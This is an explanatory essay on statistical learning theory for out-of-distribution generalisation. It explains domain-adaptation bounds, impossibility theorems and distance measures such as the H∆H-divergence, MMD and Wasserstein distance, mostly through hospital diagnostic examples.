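# Out-of-distribution generalisation guarantees: what bounds on performance under distribution shift can and cannot promise

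## What would a guarantee about unseen data say?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform well on data from a different source than its training data. For example, a program that flags sepsis, built on one hospital's records, might be used in another hospital with older patients, different monitors and different record-keeping. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of inferring future performance from finite samples, has produced many upper bounds on a model's error in such new settings. Each bound is a theorem that gives a number under certain assumptions. How reassuring the number is depends on exactly what it limits, which requires some definitions to explain.

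### Domains, risk and the shift gap

A domain, which some papers call an environment, is a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y. For the sepsis program, x is a patient's chart, y is whether the patient develops sepsis, and the domain is the population of patients that one hospital sees. The training data come from the source domain S, and the model is used on the target domain T. The loss is a penalty on each prediction, and the risk of a model h on a domain is its expected loss there. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

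Nobody observes a risk directly, since that would take the whole population. Developers observe errors on a sample. Write R_S(h) and R_T(h) for the risks of the model on source and target, and R̂_S(h) for its share of errors on a sample of source cases. Then

R_T(h) = R̂_S(h) + [R_S(h) − R̂_S(h)] + [R_T(h) − R_S(h)]

This is an identity and needs no assumptions. R̂_S(h) is measured. R_S(h) − R̂_S(h) is the sampling error, which comes from testing on these patients and not on others from the same hospital. R_T(h) − R_S(h) is the shift gap, the change in risk from moving to the target distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, isolates the same gap and points out that classical theory deals only with the difference between sample and population in the training domain.

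Suppose a model errs on 8% of its test cases, and its true error rate is 8.5% at the original hospital and 15% at a new one. The sampling error is half a percentage point and the shift gap is 6.5 points. The gap depends on the model as well as on the two hospitals. For example, a model that ignores blood pressure is no less accurate when the new hospital uses different blood-pressure monitors. The gap can also be negative, if the new patients are easier to classify.

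### What 10,000 test cases settle

For a finished model, sampling error is easy to control. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats each test case as the toss of a biased coin whose bias is the true error rate. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 then limits how far the observed share of errors can stray. With m test cases, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

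|R_S(h) − R̂_S(h)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

For 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0136, so the test estimates the source risk to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 100 cases the margin is 13.6 points, and halving it always takes four times as many cases. Exact binomial calculations give somewhat narrower intervals. For a classifier with 38 errors in 100 cases, Langford gets a 90% confidence interval of 26% to 50% from the inequality and 30% to 47% from the exact method.

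The formula does not depend on the size of the model, so a regression with ten coefficients and a network with a billion weights get the same margin. But the developers must fix the model before they look at the test cases, and the cases must be independent draws from one domain. Five scans of the same patient, for example, would not be independent. Langford calls this independence the only unverifiable assumption in his framework.

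The formula does not include the target domain either. Ten million source cases would shrink the margin to about 0.04 of a point, but we would know no more about the shift gap.

Sampling error is hard to bound when a learner uses the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The learner chooses from a hypothesis class, the set of all models it could return. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the one with the lowest average loss on the training data. In a rich class, some model will fit any sample by luck, so theorists bound the sampling error of every model in the class at once, and the bound gets looser as the class gets richer. The classic measure of richness is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "flag every patient whose temperature exceeds c"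 have VC dimension 1. A single patient can be flagged or not, depending on c, but with two patients no c flags the cooler one without also flagging the warmer one.

Neural networks have very large VC dimensions. *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* (Partovi Nia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on 50,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Its VC dimension is about 4.4 million, and the theorem limits the true error rate to the training error plus 1.185. The main term of the bound is √(2 ln N / n), where n is the number of training cases and N is the most labellings of them that a class of that VC dimension could produce. Once the VC dimension exceeds n, N is 2 to the power n, and the term equals √(2 ln 2), about 1.18, whatever the value of n.

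An upper bound of 118% on an error rate is vacuous because every model satisfies it, including one that is always wrong. Bounds can become vacuous even for small networks. Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) puts the threshold on MNIST at 72 units in a fully connected first layer. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a finished model on held-out data, but they cannot use that test to measure how much the error will change under distribution shift.

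### Kinds of shift

Theorists sort shifts by which part of the distribution changes and which part stays put.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and applied to an older population. The older population includes more 80-year-olds, but an 80-year-old with a given chart has the same chance of disease in both populations.

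Under label shift, the label frequencies change but the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same, as when a disease is more common in one hospital's district but causes the same symptoms everywhere. This can have a large effect on predictions. Suppose 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy patients have a particular symptom. If 1% of patients are sick, a patient with the symptom has about an 8% chance of having the disease. If 10% are sick, the chance is 50%.

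Concept shift is a change in the probability of a label given the input. For example, when the official definition of sepsis moved from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, as Butler and colleagues recount, markers of organ dysfunction replaced markers of inflammation, so the same chart could receive a different label. Concept shift can also come from something missing in the chart. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of cancer recurrence, traces it to differing standards of care between centres and to unrecorded factors such as genomic alterations. The label-shift example also meets the definition of concept shift, since the probability of the label given the symptom changed. The separate name is useful because the label frequencies alone explain the whole change, and a few frequencies are far easier to estimate than a new rule relating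 inputs to labels.

Real shifts seldom belong to a single type. Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare mixed shifts are "more common than not", and they give a fictional example of how misidentifying a shift leads to the wrong fix. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and reweight the training data, the standard correction for covariate shift, with little effect. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient yields different readings. This changes both the distribution of readings and their relationship to sepsis, and the remedy is to recalibrate the instruments.

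### What the developers know about the target

Domain adaptation trains a model on labelled source data and some data from the target, usually without labels. For example, the target hospital might give the developers scans but not diagnoses. Domain generalisation trains a model on several source domains and no target data, as when a company trains on data from five hospitals and sells the model to a sixth.

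The available data determine what a theorem can use. With unlabelled target scans, developers can measure how far the inputs have shifted, but they cannot check whether the labels still follow the same rule. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) states that covariate shift "cannot be verified statistically" in its setting. With several source hospitals and no target data, developers can see which relations held across those hospitals, but they must assume something about how the next hospital relates to them.

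### Four promises

Guarantees about unseen domains also differ in what they cover. For example, a model used at 20 hospitals might have an error rate of 5% at 19 of them and 45% at the last. In the table, e is a domain and Q is a probability distribution over domains, here uniform over the 20 hospitals.

| Promise | Formal statement | Smallest true value of B in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One named target | R_T(h) ≤ B | 5% or 45%, depending on the hospital |
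| Average over domains | mean of R_e(h), with e drawn from Q, ≤ B | 7% |
| Most domains | probability that R_e(h) ≤ B is at least α | 5%, for α = 0.95 |
| Every domain in a set | R_e(h) ≤ B for all e in the set | 45% |

Domain adaptation theory tries to bound the error on one specified target distribution. Breitholtz and Johansson summarise most of its bounds as functions of three quantities: the error on the source sample, a measure of domain shift (often a divergence, which measures how different two distributions are) and an allowance for sampling error. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) still aims to bound the target error by the source error and a measure of shift.

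When the target is wholly unknown, the oldest approach is to bound the average risk across domains, and the survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) begins its account of domain generalisation theory with it. An average risk of 7% across the 20 hospitals is no help to the one with a risk of 45%, but it does limit how many can fare badly. At most a fifth can have a risk of 35% or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 7%. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) converts an average-case bound into a high-confidence bound on the error in unseen domains by also limiting how much the risk varies between them. If the risk is the same in every domain, the variance is zero and the average bound applies to each one.

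A promise about every domain in a set is the strongest of the four and depends entirely on the set. If the set includes hospitals where the labels follow an arbitrary rule, no model can meet it, which is one reason every guarantee of this kind needs assumptions about the shift. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that training for the worst case tends to produce overly cautious models, tuned to outcomes that are unlikely in practice, while training for the average can leave the model performing poorly on large groups of domains. They propose the promise about most domains instead. Its parameter α runs from 0.5, the median hospital, to 1, the worst case, and they suggest that Q could be a distribution over candidate hospitals. This promise requires assuming that such a distribution exists and that the training hospitals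 and the next one are all drawn from it.

The α in this promise is easy to confuse with the confidence level 1 − δ in Hoeffding's inequality. The confidence level accounts for chance in which patients were in the test set, while α accounts for chance in which hospital buys the model. A theorem about performance on most domains usually contains both, and "95%" can refer to either.

### True, tight, computable, or good at ranking

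A bound is valid if it holds with the stated confidence whenever its assumptions do. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) gives the example of a function that always returns 2, which is a valid bound on classification error but a useless one, because the error cannot exceed 1. The same paper suggests grading bounds by how much data they would need before they stop being vacuous, which distinguishes bounds that are close to being informative from those that are far from it.

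A bound is tight if it is close to the true error. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), Valle-Pérez and Louis say a bound should at least be below 100%, and ideally as close to the true error as possible. With two equally common labels, random guessing is wrong half the time, so a bound of 60% is formally non-vacuous but useless to a hospital. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for models with far more parameters than training cases, no bound that depends only on the training set, the chosen model and the hypothesis class can be tight across all distributions and learning algorithms. Such a bound has to be large enough to cover the cases where the error is high, so it overestimates the error in some cases where it is low. The theorem doesn't rule out a bound that is tight for a particular algorithm and distribution.

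Breitholtz and Johansson distinguish two reasons why a bound may not be computable in practice. A term may be impossible to estimate because it depends on data nobody has, such as target labels. Or the data may suffice, but the calculation may be intractable for a neural network, for instance because it requires a search over every model in the class. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives one bound that contains unknown quantities and a second that replaces them with computable approximations. It recommends the second for certifying a given model "rather than understanding generalization".

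Some researchers set a lower standard for a bound and test only whether it ranks models correctly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) compares measures partly by their rankings, because so many bounds are numerically vacuous that comparing their values would not be very informative. A measure that gives 300%, 400% and 500% for three models with true error rates of 3%, 4% and 5% still ranks them correctly. A team could use it to choose among the three, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether the best one is safe enough to install, because that depends on how large the error is.

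## Why is no guarantee possible without assumptions about the shift?

A short proof shows that developers with labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs cannot bound the target risk unless they assume something about how the two domains are related.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a pneumonia model learns from a hospital that treats only adults, and 30% of the patients at the target hospital are children. Now consider two possible worlds. Adults have the same labels in both, but every child who has pneumonia in world A is healthy in world B, and vice versa. The developers receive the same labelled adults and the same unlabelled target charts in either world, so their learning algorithm returns the same model h. For each child, h is right in one world and wrong in the other. If e_A(h) and e_B(h) are its error rates on children in the two worlds, then

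e_A(h) + e_B(h) = 1

At least one of the two rates must be 50% or more, and children are 30% of the target, so the target risk is at least 15% in one of the worlds. More generally, if a share α of the target lies outside the source's support (the set of inputs the source can produce), no learner can guarantee a target risk below α/2. More data doesn't help, because the extra adults and extra unlabelled charts would also be the same in both worlds. Randomised algorithms don't help either, because their expected error rates in the two worlds still add up to 1. The argument assumes that the model must diagnose every patient, so it doesn't apply to a model that may decline to diagnose children.

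Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because in each world a single rule relates charts to labels at both hospitals. The source data never show the part of the rule that covers children.

### Which assumptions are enough together?

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether three common assumptions rule out such pairs of worlds. The first is covariate shift. The second is a small H∆H divergence between the source and target inputs, which counts only differences that could affect how often two models in the class disagree. The third is a small joint error λ, the smallest sum of source and target risk that any single model in the class achieves. In the paper, a learner succeeds if, with high probability, its target risk is within ε of the lowest the class allows. This is a modest standard, since a learner can meet it and still do badly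 if every model in the class does badly.

A 2006 theorem shows that ordinary training succeeds if the divergence between the training and test distributions and the joint error are both small. Assuming covariate shift and only one of these two conditions is not enough to guarantee success.

Covariate shift and a small divergence are insufficient even for simple rules of the form "flag every patient whose temperature exceeds c". Suppose the source hospital's thermometers report only odd hundredths of a degree (37.01, 37.03 and so on up to 38.99) and the target's report only even hundredths (37.02 up to 39.00), with all 100 readings equally likely at each hospital. The shares of the two populations in any temperature range differ by at most one percentage point, so the divergence is tiny. All the source patients are healthy. The target patients are all healthy in world A and all sick in world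 B. No reading occurs at both hospitals, so covariate shift holds trivially in both worlds, and the learner cannot tell which one it is in. In world B the joint error is large, because a cut-off that is right about the target patients is wrong about the source patients, and the two error rates of any cut-off add up to at least 99%.

A similar construction works for covariate shift with a small joint error. Suppose the source patients are spread evenly over ages 0 to 100, and a drug works for those under 85, fails between 85 and 95, and works again above 95. The target is a care home where everyone is over 95, and the class contains the rules "the drug works for everyone younger than t". In world A the drug works for all the residents, and in world B it works for none of them. Covariate shift holds in both worlds if ages are recorded in days and, above 95, source patients have only odd ages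 and residents only even ones. The joint error is also small in both. In world A, the rule that the drug works for everyone is right for all the residents and wrong for 10% of source patients. In world B, the rule with t = 85 is right for all the residents and wrong for 5% of source patients. But the divergence is large, because people over 95 make up 5% of the source and 100% of the target.

In both constructions, Ben-David and colleagues prove that for every learner and every sample size, some labelling of the target gives the learner an error of at least one half with probability at least one half. They conclude that covariate shift is in a sense irrelevant in this setting, because it can't replace either of the other two assumptions and adds nothing once both hold.

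The care home also shows that no choice of algorithm is safe. Reweighting gives more weight to source patients who resemble the target patients. Here those are the over-95s for whom the drug worked, so a reweighted learner predicts that it will work for the residents. Ordinary training picks t = 85, because that is wrong about 5% of the source rather than 10%, and predicts that the drug will fail. The developers see the same data in both worlds, but with enough of it, reweighting is right about every resident in world A and wrong about every resident in world B, while ordinary training does the reverse.

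The two sites in these examples never share an input, but the results would be the same if the source included each missing input with a very small probability, since a sample of realistic size would almost never contain those inputs. So overlap, the condition that every possible target input is also possible in the source, does not help by itself.

### How much data is needed when the source covers the target?

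Urner (2013) writes in her doctoral thesis, *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, that it is not surprising for learning to fail when the training sample misses significant parts of the target. Ben-David and Urner (2012) give a more surprising result in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, where the source covers the target well. They assume covariate shift and that no input is more than twice as likely in the target as in the source. The learner also knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect model for the target.

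Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact bound. Let s be the number of labelled source cases, t the number of unlabelled target cases and |X| the number of possible inputs. No algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

s + t < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| )

A chart with 30 yes-or-no entries has about 1.07 billion possible values. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the learner needs at least 29,000 cases. That minimum rises to about 940,000 with 40 entries and about 10¹⁵ with 100.

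Urner points out that learners can fail here even if they only have to choose between "everyone is sick" and "everyone is healthy". Suppose the source draws evenly from all possible charts, half of which belong to sick patients, in no discernible pattern. The target draws evenly from either the sick half or the healthy half, so each target chart is exactly twice as likely in the target as in the source. One labelled target patient would be enough to tell which half it is. Without one, the learner has to find a chart that appears in both samples and read its label from the source copy. With s source charts and t target charts, the expected number of matches is st/|X|, so s and t must be around the square root of |X|. The same arithmetic applies in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.

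This result is consistent with earlier theorems that guarantee success for reweighting when the density ratio (how much more likely an input is in the target than in the source) is bounded. Urner explains that those theorems assume the learner already knows the ratio, whereas in her result the learner has to estimate it. In the example, the ratio is 2 for charts in the target's half and 0 for the others. A learner who knew this could find one source patient with a ratio of 2 and copy that patient's label.

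Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which a sample not much larger than the lower bound is enough. Most of the sample can be unlabelled target cases, and learning needs no more labelled source cases than it ordinarily would. This makes the data cheaper to collect, but a hospital still can't collect 10¹⁵ charts, even unlabelled ones.

The example is hard because similar charts have unrelated labels. If similar inputs usually have the same label, a learner can give each target patient the label of the most similar source patient. Ben-David presents an error bound for this nearest-neighbour method. The bound requires covariate shift and a bounded density ratio, but no target data. One of its terms shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the number of source cases and d is the number of features, so with ten features, halving that term takes 2,048 times as many source cases.

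### Why can't developers check for covariate shift?

To check for covariate shift, developers would have to compare how labels depend on inputs in the two domains, and without target labels they can estimate only the source side. A bound in Wang and Mao (2022), *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, separates what they can see from what they can't. For error rates it becomes

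|R_T(h) − R_S(h)| ≤ √( ½ [ D(inputs) + D(labels given inputs) ] )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the source. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and infinite if the target can produce something the source cannot. The first term depends only on the inputs, which the developers have from both hospitals. If the target includes children and the source doesn't, this term is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The second term depends on the target labels. Assuming covariate shift means setting this term to zero, and the developers cannot check that assumption with unlabelled data.

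Developers who lack target labels sometimes let the source model label the target cases, then train on those labels. Wang and Mao warn that this can make things worse. If the model gives zero probability to a patient's true label, the divergence between the true labels and the model's labels is infinite, even when the inputs match perfectly.

Even target labels may not show whether covariate shift holds. Ben-David and colleagues note that when there are far more possible inputs than sampled cases, the same input will rarely appear in both samples. Any pattern of labels is then consistent with covariate shift, as in the thermometer example. To test for covariate shift, developers would have to assume that similar inputs have similar label probabilities.

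Assuming a small joint error instead of covariate shift doesn't avoid the problem, because the joint error includes a target risk. Breitholtz and Johansson observe that bounding it from above is equivalent to the developers' original problem. Of the 25 published domain adaptation bounds they list, 22 contain a term that developers cannot estimate without target labels.

The case for assuming covariate shift therefore has to come from knowledge of the subject. Urner gives the example of tagging words by part of speech, where it is reasonable to expect an adjective to be an adjective in any kind of document. The assumption is less reasonable for sepsis, where hospitals may use different definitions or monitors.

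### Are real shifts kinder than the worst case?

The impossibility theorems show that every learner fails on some target, but not that such targets are common. The target might be one that few people would expect in practice, such as a patient's health depending on whether the last digit of a thermometer reading is odd.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, agree that no bound is possible without assumptions, but they object to treating the true labels as if they were chosen to make a particular model fail, since the labels are fixed in advance. If every reasonably simple labelling that fits the source data implies a low target error, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true labelling. To test this, they train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on source data and disagree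 with it as much as possible on target data. If the critic can't disagree much on target data, they infer that the first model's error there is low.

In the thermometer example, a model that calls everyone healthy would pass this test, because no cut-off rule can agree with it on the odd readings and disagree on the even ones. That result is correct in world A and wrong in world B, and preferring world A seems sensible. In the pneumonia example, the method gives a warning. If the critic can distinguish children from adults, it can agree with the model on the adults and disagree on every child, which adds as much as 30 percentage points to the bound.

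The method assumes that the true labels disagree with the model no more than the critic does, after subtracting each one's disagreement on the source. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They support it by showing that the bound held in nearly all their tests on image datasets. That is a good reason to trust the bound on similar shifts, but a hospital would still have to argue that its own shift is similar.

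Another way to avoid the worst case is to average over possible worlds. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, assume that the source, the target and the labelling rule are drawn together from a probability distribution π, which the learner knows. The best learner then updates π on the data and gives each target input its most probable label. Suppose that, in the pneumonia example, π gives world A a 99% chance and world B a 1% chance. A learner that assumes world A has an average error of 1% on children, far below the worst case of 50% or more.

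But the source labels and target inputs can't justify the 99%. Those data are equally probable in both worlds, so by Bayes' theorem the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many patients the developers collect. If the right odds were even, the average error on children would be 50%, and the developers would see nothing unusual in their data. To defend the 99%, they might cite medical evidence that pneumonia looks the same in children, or the record of similar models at other hospitals that treat both groups.

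Ben-David and colleagues suggest that a useful assumption should be mathematically precise, strong enough to yield a guarantee, and possible for an expert in the field to judge for the task at hand. Their impression in 2010 was that very few assumptions then in use met these requirements.

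## What do bounds based on the distance between domains promise?

The best-known bound in domain adaptation holds for any two domains, however different. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because one of its terms depends on the target labels and can be large. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every model h in a class H satisfies

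R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d_H∆H(S, T) + λ

The first term is the source risk, which developers can estimate from labelled source cases.

The second term is half the H∆H-divergence, which measures how differently pairs of models behave in the two domains. Two models disagree on a patient if one flags the patient and the other does not. Each pair of models h and h′ disagrees on some share of the source patients and some share of the target patients, and the term is the largest gap between those shares for any pair:

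½ d_H∆H(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

The joint error λ is large when no single model works well in both places, for example because two hospitals define sepsis differently.

### Where the bound comes from

Let h* be the model with the lowest sum of source and target risk. If h is wrong about a target patient, then either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree, so

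R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*)

By the definition of the divergence, the two models cannot disagree much more often in the target than in the source:

P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d_H∆H(S, T)

And if they disagree about a source patient, one of them must be wrong:

P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*)

Adding the three lines gives the bound, since R_S(h*) + R_T(h*) = λ. The middle line compares models only with each other, so developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled patient data.

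The proof would also work with a cruder distance, the largest gap between the two domains in the probability of any set of patients. For the hospitals with odd and even thermometer readings, that gap is 100 percentage points, although the H∆H-divergence is tiny. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues add that nobody can estimate the cruder distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, but that one can estimate the H∆H-divergence if the class has a finite VC dimension.

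The allowance for estimating the divergence from samples can be large. With m unlabelled cases from each domain and a class of VC dimension d, it is

4 √( (2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

With 10,000 cases from each hospital and 95% confidence, this adds 19 percentage points for cut-off rules and more than 700 for a linear classifier with 1,600 inputs.

Even with unlimited data, the bound can be loose when the two domains are identical. Suppose the labels are so noisy that the best model errs on 10% of patients at each hospital. The divergence is 0 and λ is 20%, so the bound for that model is 30%, three times its actual error.

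### The same number in two worlds

Suppose source inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, target inputs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, and each model predicts 1 above some cut-off. Two such models disagree on the inputs between their cut-offs. Models with cut-offs of 0 and 0.5 disagree on half of the source and none of the target. No other pair has a larger difference between its source and target disagreement, so the divergence term is 0.5. If the true labels also follow a cut-off, λ is 0.

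| True cut-off | Learned cut-off | Source error | Bound | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 2% | 52% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the model is wrong only about inputs between 0.3 and 0.32, and the target has no inputs in that range. The divergence term is still 0.5, because it depends on the worst pair of cut-offs in the class, not on the true and learned cut-offs. In the second row, the true and learned cut-offs are a worst pair. Every source label is 0, so any cut-off of 1.0 or more fits the source perfectly, and the learner happens to pick one that is wrong about half of the target.

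A different formula using the same three terms would not help. If the learner in the first row had found 0.3 exactly, its source error would be 0, and all three terms would match those in the second row, so any bound that depends only on these terms must allow a target error of 50% in both cases.

However, the source labels contain more information than the source error. In the first world, developers can tell from the labels that the true cut-off is close to 0.3. If they consider only models with a source error of at most 2%, the cut-offs lie between 0.28 and 0.32. Any two of these models disagree on at most 4% of the source and none of the target, so the bound falls to 6%. In the second world, models with cut-offs of 1.0 and 1.5 both fit the source, so the bound stays at 50%. Several published bounds restrict the class to promising models in this way, but Breitholtz and Johansson regard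 them as intractable for neural networks because the promising subset is hard to find.

### Telling the domains apart

To estimate a divergence, developers can train a classifier to guess which domain an input came from. They label each source patient 0 and each target patient 1, ignoring the diagnoses. If the best classifier in the chosen class mistakes a share e_S of source patients for target patients and a share e_T of target patients for source patients, then

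½ d = 1 − (e_S + e_T)

If a classifier can only guess, the shares of the source and target that it gets wrong add up to 1, so the divergence is 0. If it is always right, ½ d = 1. In the cut-off example, the rule "everything below 0.5 is from the source" is wrong about half of the source and none of the target, so ½ d = 0.5, as before.

The formula requires the error of the best classifier, which training may not find. Suppose the developers' classifier is wrong about 30% of each domain, while the best one would be wrong about 10%. They would report a divergence term of 0.4 when the true value is 0.8, and their "bound" might be lower than the actual target error. For the H∆H-divergence, the classifier must also come from the set of disagreement regions, which is usually richer than the original class. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge both problems in their experiment. They use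 a linear classifier, which gives a lower bound on the divergence when the theorem needs an upper bound, because finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general. Breitholtz and Johansson make the same point about neural networks.

In that experiment, models predict whether Amazon reviews are positive or negative from the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs. The sources are reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware, and the target is reviews of clothing. More distant sources, as measured by the domain classifier, led to higher target errors, so the divergence was useful for ranking the sources. But for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above 0.5, so the bound allowed more errors than a coin toss would make, and the divergence was not useful for certifying a model.

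Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues ignored λ in this experiment, reasoning that words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab found in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* that neural networks can generalise well to domains that are easy to tell apart, so a large divergence doesn't have to mean a large error.

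### Other distances

The H∆H-divergence counts disagreements, so it suits classification. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend it to other losses with the discrepancy distance:

disc(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of | E_S[L(h, h′)] − E_T[L(h, h′)] |

Here L(h, h′) is the loss of one model's prediction when the other's serves as the label. When the loss counts errors, the discrepancy equals ½ d_H∆H. For a regression example, suppose models predict the length of a hospital stay in days as w times a severity score, with w between 0 and 1, and the loss is the absolute difference. The largest disagreement is between w = 0 and w = 1, so the discrepancy is the difference between the hospitals' average scores, which is two days if the averages are 4 and 6. If the averages are equal, the discrepancy is zero even if one hospital has far more extreme cases, because any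 two models in this class disagree by the same average amount at both hospitals.

Mansour and colleagues also replace λ. Their bound adds the target risk of the best target model, the discrepancy, and two disagreements on source inputs, one between h and the best source model and the other between the best source model and the best target model. In the noisy-label example above, where the same model is best at both hospitals, the bound is 10% instead of 30%. Computing it still requires target labels, because it depends on the best target model and that model's error. They propose reweighting the source sample to minimise the discrepancy. In the cut-off example, no weights can bring the discrepancy below 0.5, since half of the target lies above every source input.

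The Wasserstein distance is the average distance probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the cut-off example, every source input moves up by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. Bounds of this kind multiply the distance by a Lipschitz constant, the most the loss can change per unit of distance, and add the result to the source loss. An error count jumps from 0 to 1 at a model's cut-off, so the theorems require a smoother loss. If that loss can rise from 0 to 1 over 0.1 units, the constant is 10 and the added term is 10 × 0.5 = 5, or 500 percentage points.

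*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in label frequencies from changes in the features of each class. Its bound applies the Wasserstein distance only to the features. For the label frequencies, it multiplies the change in each label's frequency by the model's source error on that label. Suppose a model misses 20% of sick patients and flags 5% of healthy ones, and the sick make up 1% of the source and 10% of the target. If the features of each group stay the same, the source error is about 5.2% and the bound is 7.4%, close to the target error of 6.5%. But calculating the bound requires the target's label frequencies, which developers may not know.

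Yeom and colleagues then replace the Wasserstein distance with a sum that they can minimise in training, which includes the diameter of the feature space. No Wasserstein distance can exceed this diameter, so the sum is always at least as large as the largest possible distance. The sum may be a useful training objective, but it can't show that a feature shift is small.

Kernel bounds use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are, and it defines a set of smooth functions. The MMD is the largest difference, over all functions in that set, between a function's source average and its target average. Developers can calculate it with a closed formula from the similarities between pairs of inputs, without searching over models. Breitholtz and Johansson class the kernel and Wasserstein bounds in their survey as tractable for neural networks, unlike those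 based on the H∆H-divergence or the discrepancy distance, but most of these tractable bounds still need target labels.

Another approach is to divide the inputs into K cells and compare only the share of cases in each cell, so that a shift within a cell adds nothing to the bound. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound of this type that doesn't depend on the number of models in the class. The bound adds twice the amount by which the loss can vary within a cell, which smaller cells reduce, and a sampling term that grows with K, which using fewer, larger cells reduces. For an error rate, the sampling term alone is above 100% with 1,000 cells and 10,000 cases.

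All these distances can be smaller for a problem that can't be solved than for one that can. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) illustrates this flaw by comparing the MMD in two problems. In the first, the source covers the whole target, so under covariate shift enough source data would be sufficient to learn the labels. In the second, part of the target lies outside the source. The MMD is smaller in the second problem, although only the first is solvable. The H∆H-divergence can mislead in the same way. If the source is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the target from 0 to 0.1, the divergence term is 0.9, although a tenth of the source cases lie in the target's range. For the target that runs from 0.5 to 1.5, half of which lies outside the source, the term is only 0.5.

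### Making the domains look alike

The bound has inspired training methods designed to reduce source risk and divergence together, because these are the two terms that developers can estimate. A network converts each input x into features z = g(x), then predicts the label from z. Training minimises the source error plus a penalty for any difference between the source and target distributions of z. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a second network learns to predict the domain from the features, while the first learns features that make this difficult.

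The methods can work well. In a standard test, the source is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the target is MNIST-M, which places the same kind of digits over random photographs. Johansson and colleagues report that earlier studies reached more than 55% accuracy by training on source data alone, more than 80% by adding unlabelled target images, and more than 95% by using target labels. The original images of the two domains barely overlap, so these results suggest that domains can share useful features even without overlap.

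The bound doesn't explain this success, however, because changing the features can also change λ. Johansson and colleagues show that switching to a particular set of features can shrink the divergence but cannot lower λ and may raise it. The models that use those features are a subset of all the models the network could represent, so the best of them cannot have a lower joint error than the best overall. During training, developers see the divergence fall but don't see any rise in λ.

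Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct an example in which λ rises from 0 to 1. The single input could be a blood potassium level, on a scale where readings between −0.5 and 1.5 are safe. Source patients have readings spread evenly from −1 to 0, and target patients from 1 to 2. A model that labels readings between −0.5 and 1.5 as safe is right about every patient. Suppose g then adds 1 to each source reading and subtracts 1 from each target reading, as if the developers had rescaled each hospital's readings to run from 0 to 1. The two distributions become identical, but the safe patients are now those above 0.5 in the source and those below 0.5 in the target. For example, a dangerously low source reading of −0.7 and a safe target reading of 1.3 both become 0.3.

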